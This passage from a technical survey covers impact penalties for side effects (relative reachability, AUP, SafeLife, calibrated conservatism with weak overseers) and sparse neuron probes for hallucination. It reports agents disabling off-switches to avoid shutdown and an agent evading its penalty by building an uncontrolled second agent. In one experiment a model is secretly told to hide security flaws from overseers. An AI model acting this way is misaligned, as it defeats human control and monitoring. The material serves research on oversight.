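d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)
$$

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, uses goals in place of states. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could go on to collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent then receives

$$
R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}
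$$

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. These rewards don't have to include anything the designer wants, and Turner and colleagues drew them at random.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks:

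$$
r_{\mathrm{aux}}=\beta D\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]
$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, $N_i$ is the number of steps the task would take, and $D$ is 1 at the end of the episode and $1-\gamma$ before it. Without the baseline $s'$, the exponent would be just $N_i(s)$, and the agent would gain by saving the sushi for later tasks.

In a world without randomness, this bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose a task would take 10 steps from the baseline state but takes 12 from the agent's state. Its bonus is $0.99^{12}\approx0.886$, when it could have been $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$. The shortfall of about 0.018 is exactly what the task adds to the sum in relative reachability.

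### The box world, step by step

In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every move. The shortest route requires pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route requires pushing the box to the right, and the agent can later push it back.

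A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state doesn't help. The box in the corner rules out a return, but so does the box on the right, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of it after pushing it back. Both routes incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

Relative reachability does distinguish them. To put numbers on it, suppose that the world has 100 states, that pushing the box into the corner makes 90 of them unreachable and pushing it right makes 20 unreachable, and that the safe route takes two extra moves. If the penalty applies once and we ignore the small penalties for ordinary moves, the outcome depends on the weight $\beta$:

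- At $\beta=1$, the safe route saves 0.7 in penalties and costs 2 in moves, so the agent pushes the box into the corner.
- At $\beta=10$, it saves 7, so the agent takes the safe route.
- At $\beta=300$, even pushing the box right costs 60, which is more than the goal is worth, so the agent leaves the box alone and never arrives.

Whether pushing the box counts as a sparse change also depends on the basis. The push changes one entry in a list of objects and their positions, but 90 out of 100 entries in a list of reachable states.

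### A thousand goals

An impact penalty can be read as a sparsity assumption with two parts. The first is that some plan completes the task and changes little else. The second is that the changes worth penalizing are few and large enough to stand out from the trivial ones.

The second hope matters for how the penalty adds up changes. Suppose the agent has 1,000 auxiliary goals. Smashing a vase lowers the value of one goal by 1, while releasing a little smoke lowers the value of all 1,000 goals by 0.001 each.

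| Penalty | Smashing the vase | Releasing the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared changes | 1 | 0.001 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 0.001 |
| Sum of changes larger than 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

AUP adds up absolute changes, as does relative reachability, except that it counts only decreases. Dividing by the number of goals, as relative reachability does with states, doesn't affect the comparison. (The sum of squares was good at detecting dense change in the statistical example because the dense and sparse changes there had equal sums of squares. Here they have equal absolute sums.)

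A threshold makes sense if changes of 0.001 are noise or too small to matter, but an agent that releases smoke 1,000 times lowers every goal by 1. With the stepwise baseline, its penalties add up to 1,000 under the absolute sum, 1 under the sum of squares, and 0 under the threshold. With the inaction baseline, the changes accumulate, and the penalty under the threshold becomes positive at the eleventh release.

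If 1,000 agents each release smoke once, no single agent's change exceeds the threshold, whatever the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence, but call this a patch for one particular problem.

The absolute sum has the opposite weakness. It penalizes the smoke as much as the vase even if the smoke is harmless, so no choice of weight can permit one and prevent the other.

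### Results in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and deviation measure in the sushi, vase and box worlds. With the stepwise baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility behaved well in all three. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either measure took the sushi, and with the inaction baseline, most agents put the vase back on the belt. Penalizing only the inability to return to the baseline state failed in the box world under every baseline. These results make the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers picked each penalty's weight using a performance score that counted the side effect, which a designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance can't do.

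Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five worlds, using 30 random goals and the same weight in each. A version that planned nine steps ahead got the best possible outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed in two, putting a vase back on a belt in one and disabling an off-switch in the other. The off-switch failure came from counting only decreases. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to pursue its goals, so it is not penalized. AUP uses the absolute value of the change, so it penalizes that gain too.

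The version of AUP that compared outcomes only at the next step disabled the off switch, so looking further ahead was essential. For a goal that gives 1 point per step, staying switched on is worth 250 more than shutdown when $\gamma=0.996$, but comparing only the next step shows a difference of 1.

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing increases discourages improvements. An agent may also be able to avoid the penalty. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can avoid a penalty on its own gains in ability by building a second agent that it doesn't control, since the measure covers only what the first agent can do.

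The future-tasks experiments chose the weight more fairly, as the largest that still let the agent finish its task. They counted the average number of side effects per episode (or, in the sushi world, the average number of interferences):

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
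| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run. The neural network estimate, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed for larger worlds, removed about two thirds of the side effects in the largest.

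These worlds test the baseline and the deviation measure well, but they barely test sparsity assumptions, because most levels offer a single possible side effect. An absolute sum, a sum of squares and a threshold could probably all prevent it with a suitable weight, so the results don't show how any of them would handle harm spread thinly over many things.

### Undoing, delay and doing nothing

Sometimes we want an agent to offset the effects of its actions, unlike in the example of the vase on the belt. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and forward simulation, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the vase breaking, so closing the door doesn't reduce the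 penalty. With the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, which made agents put the rescued vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss combining the two by allowing all offsetting but rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. They object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that a reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh the harm the agent does. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved, and suggest using a causal model to distinguish the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the steps toward completing it, which the agent may undo.

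Doing nothing isn't always a safe default either. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. That crash would also ruin whatever the agent might have damaged in the car, so, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Simulating forward has a similar flaw, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with a jump. If the simulated agent does nothing after leaving the ground, it can't prepare for the landing.

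### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which calls avoiding side effects a large and unsolved problem. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it, and the disruption can spread. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds.

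In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earned reward for growing grey cells in marked places, and in the fourth for removing red ones. The reward didn't depend on the green cells, which stood for everything else that people might care about. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

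The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which it obtained without human guidance. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input) learned to summarize each view of the grid as a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward from different states. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. For most tasks, Turner and colleagues trained on four sets of eight random levels, with five runs per set.

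They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, run without a penalty. They also tried a simple penalty, roughly the L1 distance between the current grid and the starting grid.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward | Simple L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow cells, easy | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's | Also few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal to PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
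| Grow cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Grow cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

The L1 penalty failed on the last task, where the grid changes constantly by itself, because it penalized the agent for those changes. AUP did well there. On the three tasks where the grid is otherwise still, the L1 penalty mostly matched or beat AUP on side effects. This is unsurprising, since the distance between grids in those tasks is close to the side-effect score itself. In effect, the penalty's choice of basis was a correct guess. AUP penalizes the agent only slightly for moving a crate and later putting it back, whereas the L1 penalty applies for as long as the crate is out of place.

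The agents were evaluated on the levels they had trained on. In further runs, some agents were given a new level in every episode. AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO in every setting tried, although side effect scores tended to rise with the number of levels.

### Why one random goal was enough

Surprisingly, a single random goal protected the green cells. This would be unlikely if side effects were sparse across goals. Suppose a side effect changes the value of one goal in a thousand. One random goal would then be affected 0.1% of the time, and 30 random goals would include an affected one only about 3% of the time. If the side effect changed the value of half of all goals, five random goals would include an affected one about 97% of the time.

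In the grid-world experiments, Turner and colleagues had already found that five random goals were enough, and concluded that the values of different goals are correlated. In the SafeLife paper, they suggest that destroying patterns lowers the value of a wide range of goals. If so, AUP works because harmful effects are dense in the space of goals rather than sparse. "Low-rank" would be a better description, because a few common factors, such as how much of the environment is still intact, affect nearly every goal.

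The SafeLife results only partly support this explanation. If any goal worked, a second method that used a random weighted sum of the pixels as the auxiliary reward should have done as well. It cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells but had little effect on the other three tasks. Adding goals should also have done no harm, but agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, and Turner and colleagues were not sure why. The autoencoder's number may work because it depends on how the grid looks, so any visible damage changes it. Measuring how each kind of damage affects the values of a few hundred unrelated goals would be a more direct test.

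AUP's reliance on correlations between goals also limits what it can protect. If one person treasures a particular vase and its loss affects almost no other goal, a handful of random goals probably won't include one that the loss affects. In the thousand-goal example, AUP penalizes smashing the vase only because the one affected goal is on the list.

### Every action changes almost everything

The most basic objection to impact penalties is that every action rearranges vast numbers of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the differences grow with time and some become important. In their example, an AI serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this decides an election. They don't want to count that as high impact, because in such a close election any small event could have had the same effect.

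They propose to ignore most of the detail. Describe the world by a very long list of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values on the list count as the same. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$ and $X$ is the event that someone turns the AI on, the penalty is

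$$
\max_w\left|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\right|
$$

The breakfast has little effect on this penalty, since nobody could have predicted its consequences and the probabilities barely move. The measurements only have to be numerous and varied enough that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them. They don't have to be things that people value.

This proposal is based on the assumption that a harmless plan would leave the list almost unchanged and a catastrophe would change many entries. Its penalty fits this assumption poorly because it measures only the largest difference in probability for any one complete description of the world. Suppose the world would be equally likely to match any of a million descriptions without the AI, and any of a million different ones with it. None of the original descriptions is still possible, but the penalty is only one in a million.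 A penalty equal to half the sum of the absolute differences would be 1, its highest possible value. Using the largest difference works if the AI steers the world towards one particular outcome, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of this measure might also work.

Choosing the measurements by physical size would not work. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that notices its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone would displace very little mass in comparison. Choosing the list therefore requires some idea of what people care about, which impact penalties were meant to avoid having to specify.

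Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent that can foresee how its footsteps will alter the weather is penalized for those changes. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent does nothing, and if the weight is low, it may cause real harm, because the measure doesn't distinguish harm from changes in the weather. They suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, instead of single simulated futures, and in 2021 knew of no method that did so.

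Starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful is not safe either. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of useful weights may be so narrow that one step down takes the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

### Choosing the variables

Some researchers accept that a person has to choose the variables. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe the world as a list of features, a few of which the agent may change freely. Lindner and colleagues explain that the agent asks a human overseer about the rest, choosing the most informative questions. This method comes closer than the others to depending openly on sparsity. A person can answer the questions in a minute if a good plan changes three features the agent is unsure about, but the questions become impractical if every plan slightly changes thousands. Krakovna and colleagues consider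 the approach promising but not general, because someone has to supply the features.

A poor choice of variables can make the penalty counterproductive. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It picks the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a larger mass of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since the AI will either release the toxic waste or shut down the plant.

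### Calibrated conservatism

Recent work addresses the choice of weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be weaker models. If overseer $i$ gives action $a$ the score $q_i(s,a)$, and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

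$$
U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|
$$

where $U$ is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. As in AUP, the penalty is an L1 distance.

The weight changes after every action, depending on the harm $\ell_t$ that the action turned out to cause, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$
\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.3$, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. The two balance when one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first $n$ actions is at most

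$$
\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}
$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, so it holds even if an adversary picks them. It does assume that the default is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it at least slightly.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how much the overseers' scores differ. If an action is more useful than the default by 1 and the scores differ by 0.1 in total, a weight of 10 is enough to block it. After 300 actions with $\eta=0.3$ and a starting weight of 0, the second term of the bound is then about 0.11. If the scores differ by only 0.001, the weight must reach 1,000 to block the action, and the second term is about 11. Since average harm can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing.

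The main experiment used 300 software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite test set. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough one was the default. Half the time, Sonnet had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the fixes after seeing four random files from the project.

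The last column of the table is a comparison that isn't in the paper. It shows the share of bugs that choosing randomly between the most and least thorough fixes would solve on average, at the same rate of hidden flaws.

| Setting | Chosen fixes with a hidden flaw | Bugs solved | Bugs solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough fix | 0% | 12.0% | |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
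| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The method kept close to its targets, as the theorem predicts, but it solved only about one to four more bugs out of 300 than the random mix. The overseers seem to have been poor at telling flawed fixes from sound ones, and the weight compensated by causing many of both to be rejected. The guarantee therefore covers how often harm happens, but provides little information about how well the overseers recognize it.

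Results were better in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, an agent without a penalty made avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward (55.5 points, compared with 54.0 without the penalty). In another game, a target of 10% cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the agent kept only 76% of its reward.

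Overman and Bayati also compared the method with AUP in a grid world where the number of animals that the agent could harm rose in summer and fell in winter. The two agents caused harm at nearly the same overall rate (22.9% of steps, compared with 22.5% for AUP), but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, while the AUP agent, with its fixed weight, earned 62. In winter, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row, although there were few animals to harm.

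The method needs someone to observe the harm after each action. Overman and Bayati say that it is not well suited to rare catastrophes, since a low average rate can still include one. It also handles small, repeated harms poorly, because the weight rises only if $\ell_t$ is greater than $\alpha$. With a target of 5%, the penalty on an agent that does harm of 0.01 with every action shrinks at every step, however large the total harm becomes.

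## Probes that read a concept from a few neurons

Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty needs someone to observe the harm an agent does. Some failures are hard to observe, such as a made-up answer that looks just like a correct one. Researchers therefore also look for signs of failure in a model's activations, usually with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from those activations. Even if a probe needs only a few neurons, that does not prove that the model represents the property in those neurons, or that changing them would change the behaviour.

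### How a sparse probe works

A linear probe gives each activation $a_i$ in a layer a weight $w_i$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$
p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_i w_i a_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as French and non-French sentences, and fits $w$ and $b$ to the labels without changing the model. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher probability than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

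A $k$-sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. Trying every combination is impractical, since a layer of 10,240 neurons has more than $10^{33}$ sets of ten. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two classes:

$$
s_i=\left|\,\text{mean of } a_i \text{ on positives}-\text{mean of } a_i \text{ on negatives}\,\right|
$$

The researcher keeps the top $k$ neurons and fits a new probe to them. The ranking favours neurons with large activations. Suppose one neuron averages 5 on French text and 4 on other text, but is often 10 above or below those averages. Another averages 0.5 and 0.1, and hardly varies. The first neuron ranks higher, although the second is a far better sign of French. The ranking also scores each neuron separately, so the top ten may all carry the same information.

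Logistic regression with an L1 penalty considers all the neurons together. It minimizes

$$
-\sum_{\text{examples}}\log p(\text{correct label})+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1
$$

and the researcher keeps the neurons whose weights are not zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them. Like the lasso, this method tends to keep just one neuron from a group of near-copies.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced $k$-sparse probing to study how language models represent concepts. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property, they started with 256 neurons and repeatedly discarded those with the smallest weights, refitting the probe each time, until only one neuron remained.

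The curve of accuracy against $k$ is meant to show how widely the model spreads a concept. If a probe on one neuron is as accurate as a probe on 256, that neuron tracks the concept closely. If accuracy keeps rising as $k$ grows, the curve doesn't show why. The concept might be in superposition across neurons that each respond to many things, or it might be a combination of simpler concepts. For example, a probe for living female footballers could need three neurons because the model has one for being alive, one for being female and one for football.

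Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond almost only to French text, to code in the Go language or to US patent documents. Larger models had sparser representations on average, but the trend varied by property. Parts of speech needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones. Some concepts may need more neurons in a larger model, for example if the model replaces one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting.

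They also set the French neurons to zero. This raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. So a neuron that reliably indicates French may contribute very little to the model's predictions on French text.

### Sparse features against ordinary probes

If SAE latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe that uses only a few of them should have an advantage, especially when there is little training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences or basketball players. They chose the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the model's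 activations directly, including a dense logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data, keeps the best and measures it on test data. They asked whether this person does better when the options include SAE probes. This is fairer than comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline, because with enough attempts some probe will win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

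SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, made positive examples as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half the labels. When they changed the test data in eight tasks, for instance by translating it, SAE probes often did worse than dense logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it had picked up the English phrase rather than the concept.

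Sparsity did help in one case. Many labels in the grammar dataset seem to be wrong, since a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On the disputed sentences, a probe using a single latent did better than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which did better than dense logistic regression. A likely reason is that a single latent has little capacity to learn the label errors.

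In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used latents from every token instead of just the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that such probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, but on 8.7% when the dense probes could also use every token. They caution that even a model's true features might offer a probe only a mild advantage, so their results don't show that SAE latents are the wrong features.

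Learned features do not clearly beat neurons either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used the same 113 tasks to compare the best single neuron with the best single transcoder latent, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse code. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071.

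### What a high score can hide

Transcoders did perform better at detecting particular two-word phrases. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that such phrases can mislead a probe. They looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases, and did the same for 20 other compounds. Many single neurons separated these examples almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases that the probe's dataset didn't include.

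Suppose "social security" occurs at one position in 100,000, and a neuron responds there and at one in 1,000 other positions. The neuron could score perfectly on the probe's dataset, but only about 1% of its activations would be on "social security".

Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 phrases. Neurons scored a mean AUC of 0.988, which seems to leave a transcoder little room to improve. They then found the passage of web text that most strongly activated the best single unit for each phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. In another model, two transcoders had the same AUC, but their passages contained the phrase 21.7% and 2.6% of the time.

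So a probe can score well on a concept that no single feature represents. Checking only the strongest response is a strict test, because a neuron could respond moderately to the phrase and more strongly to something else. Several such neurons can also jointly represent a phrase. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons that responded to "social security", the total separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed.

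A poor choice of negative examples can also inflate a score. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the others were on section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score much.

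### Predicting, carrying and causing

Researchers use sparse probes to support three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A few neurons are enough to predict the behaviour | A sparse probe scores well on new kinds of data | Whether other neurons would do as well, and whether the model uses any of them |
| Only those neurons carry the information | Probes fail without them, and repeated searches return the same ones | Whether the model uses the information |
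| Those neurons cause the behaviour | Changing them has a larger effect than changing comparable neurons | Whether other neurons also cause it |

Suppose a layer has fifty near-identical neurons for French, and later layers respond to their sum. A probe can predict French from any one of them, but switching that neuron off removes only 2% of the signal. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe may therefore miss important neurons, and recommend repeating the search without the neurons already selected until no useful ones are left.

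A learned feature can also predict one concept but affect several when it is changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE latents responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over several latents, and sparse probes generally needed about ten to reach their full accuracy. Even so, increasing the latent that best matched one concept often changed several other concepts as well.

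### Hallucination neurons

The best case for examining all three claims is a recent account of hallucination, where a model states something false as if it knew it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that the activity of fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's neurons can reliably predict when it will hallucinate, and that these neurons make it more likely to comply with what the user seems to want.

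They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each answer they measured how much every neuron contributed to the output of its layer. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and adds the vector $a_jv_j$ to the residual stream, its contribution is

$$
\frac{\lVert a_jv_j\rVert_2}{\big\lVert\sum_i a_iv_i\big\rVert_2}
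$$

They averaged this over the words that gave the answer and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". The table shows the probe's accuracy on new answers, with the accuracy from the same number of random neurons in brackets. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | Share of neurons selected | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
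|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

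This is good evidence that a few neurons can predict hallucination, although they clearly failed to do so on invented things in Llama-3.1-8B. A handful of random neurons still reached 56% to 68% on general trivia, so some of the signal must lie outside the selected set. Comparing the selected neurons with a probe on all neurons would have shown how much.

To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The effect was modest and not always steady. Compliance rose by an average of about 3 percentage points for each unit increase in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing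 the neurons does not adequately control hallucination.

They also argue that the neurons arise in pre-training, before a model learns to act as an assistant. Probes fitted to the assistant models still worked on the base models, and fine-tuning had changed these neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons.

### A five-step check

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). Detection replicated, and their probes for Gemma 3 4B had AUCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.97 on BioASQ with eight, and 0.63 on NQ-Open with four.

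The number of selected neurons depends on the method. The share that Gao and colleagues selected in Gemma-3-4B comes to about 35 neurons, four times as many as Cavus and colleagues found for the same kind of trivia question. Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty to balance the probe's accuracy against the model's performance with the neurons suppressed, while Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty and stricter labels. A short list that predicts well shows that a few neurons are enough for prediction, but its exact length is weak evidence about the model.

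Cavus and colleagues then proposed five checks that any claim to have located a behaviour in a few neurons should pass:

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the selection | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 had one |
| Stability when the data are resampled | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical and 0.45 for search questions |
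| Agreement between L1 and L2 probes | Fewer than half of the neurons in common | 10%, 25% and 0% |
| Effect of suppression | No effect beyond that of random neurons | Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points |
| Agreement between datasets | Little or no overlap | Between zero and four neurons in common |

The overlap in the resampling check is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten would score 0.43 if they shared six neurons and 0.54 if they shared seven. So the trivia selection kept roughly two thirds of its neurons from one sample to the next.

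L1 and L2 probes rank neurons differently when some neurons have near-copies, because an L2 penalty spreads the weight over all the copies. Each copy may then rank below a weaker neuron that has no copies. Only three of the 22 selected neurons were also near the top of the L2 rankings.

The correlation check is suggestive but not decisive. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron's activation accounts for only about half of the variation in the other's, so a partner is not always a full substitute. For future work, Cavus and colleagues suggest the direct test, which is to suppress the partners instead and see whether the same thing happens. They also describe their thresholds as rules of thumb.

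Comparing datasets gives stronger evidence that the selected neurons are not the only ones carrying the signal. The neurons selected for search questions and for biomedical questions did not overlap, yet a probe trained on search questions had an AUC of 0.81 on biomedical ones, so different neurons carry much of the same signal. The cut-off between "true" and "made up" transferred badly, with a balanced accuracy of only 54%. There was also some common structure, since the trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, and random selections from the model's 348,160 neurons would almost never share any.

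The evidence on causation is weaker than the headline figures suggest:

| | No change | Hallucination neurons suppressed | Hallucination neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect, but their significance tests compare suppressing those neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with suppressing random neurons. On trivia, accuracy was also 1.4 points below normal when random neurons were suppressed, so about one point of the drop is specific to the hallucination neurons.

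Accuracy is also an indirect measure of hallucination. Suppressing neurons that cause made-up answers should make a model decline to answer more often, but Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. Accuracy could therefore fall because the model guessed less often or because it got slightly worse at everything. They didn't test the model's general abilities, and they call doing so the most important next step.

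### Training only the selected units

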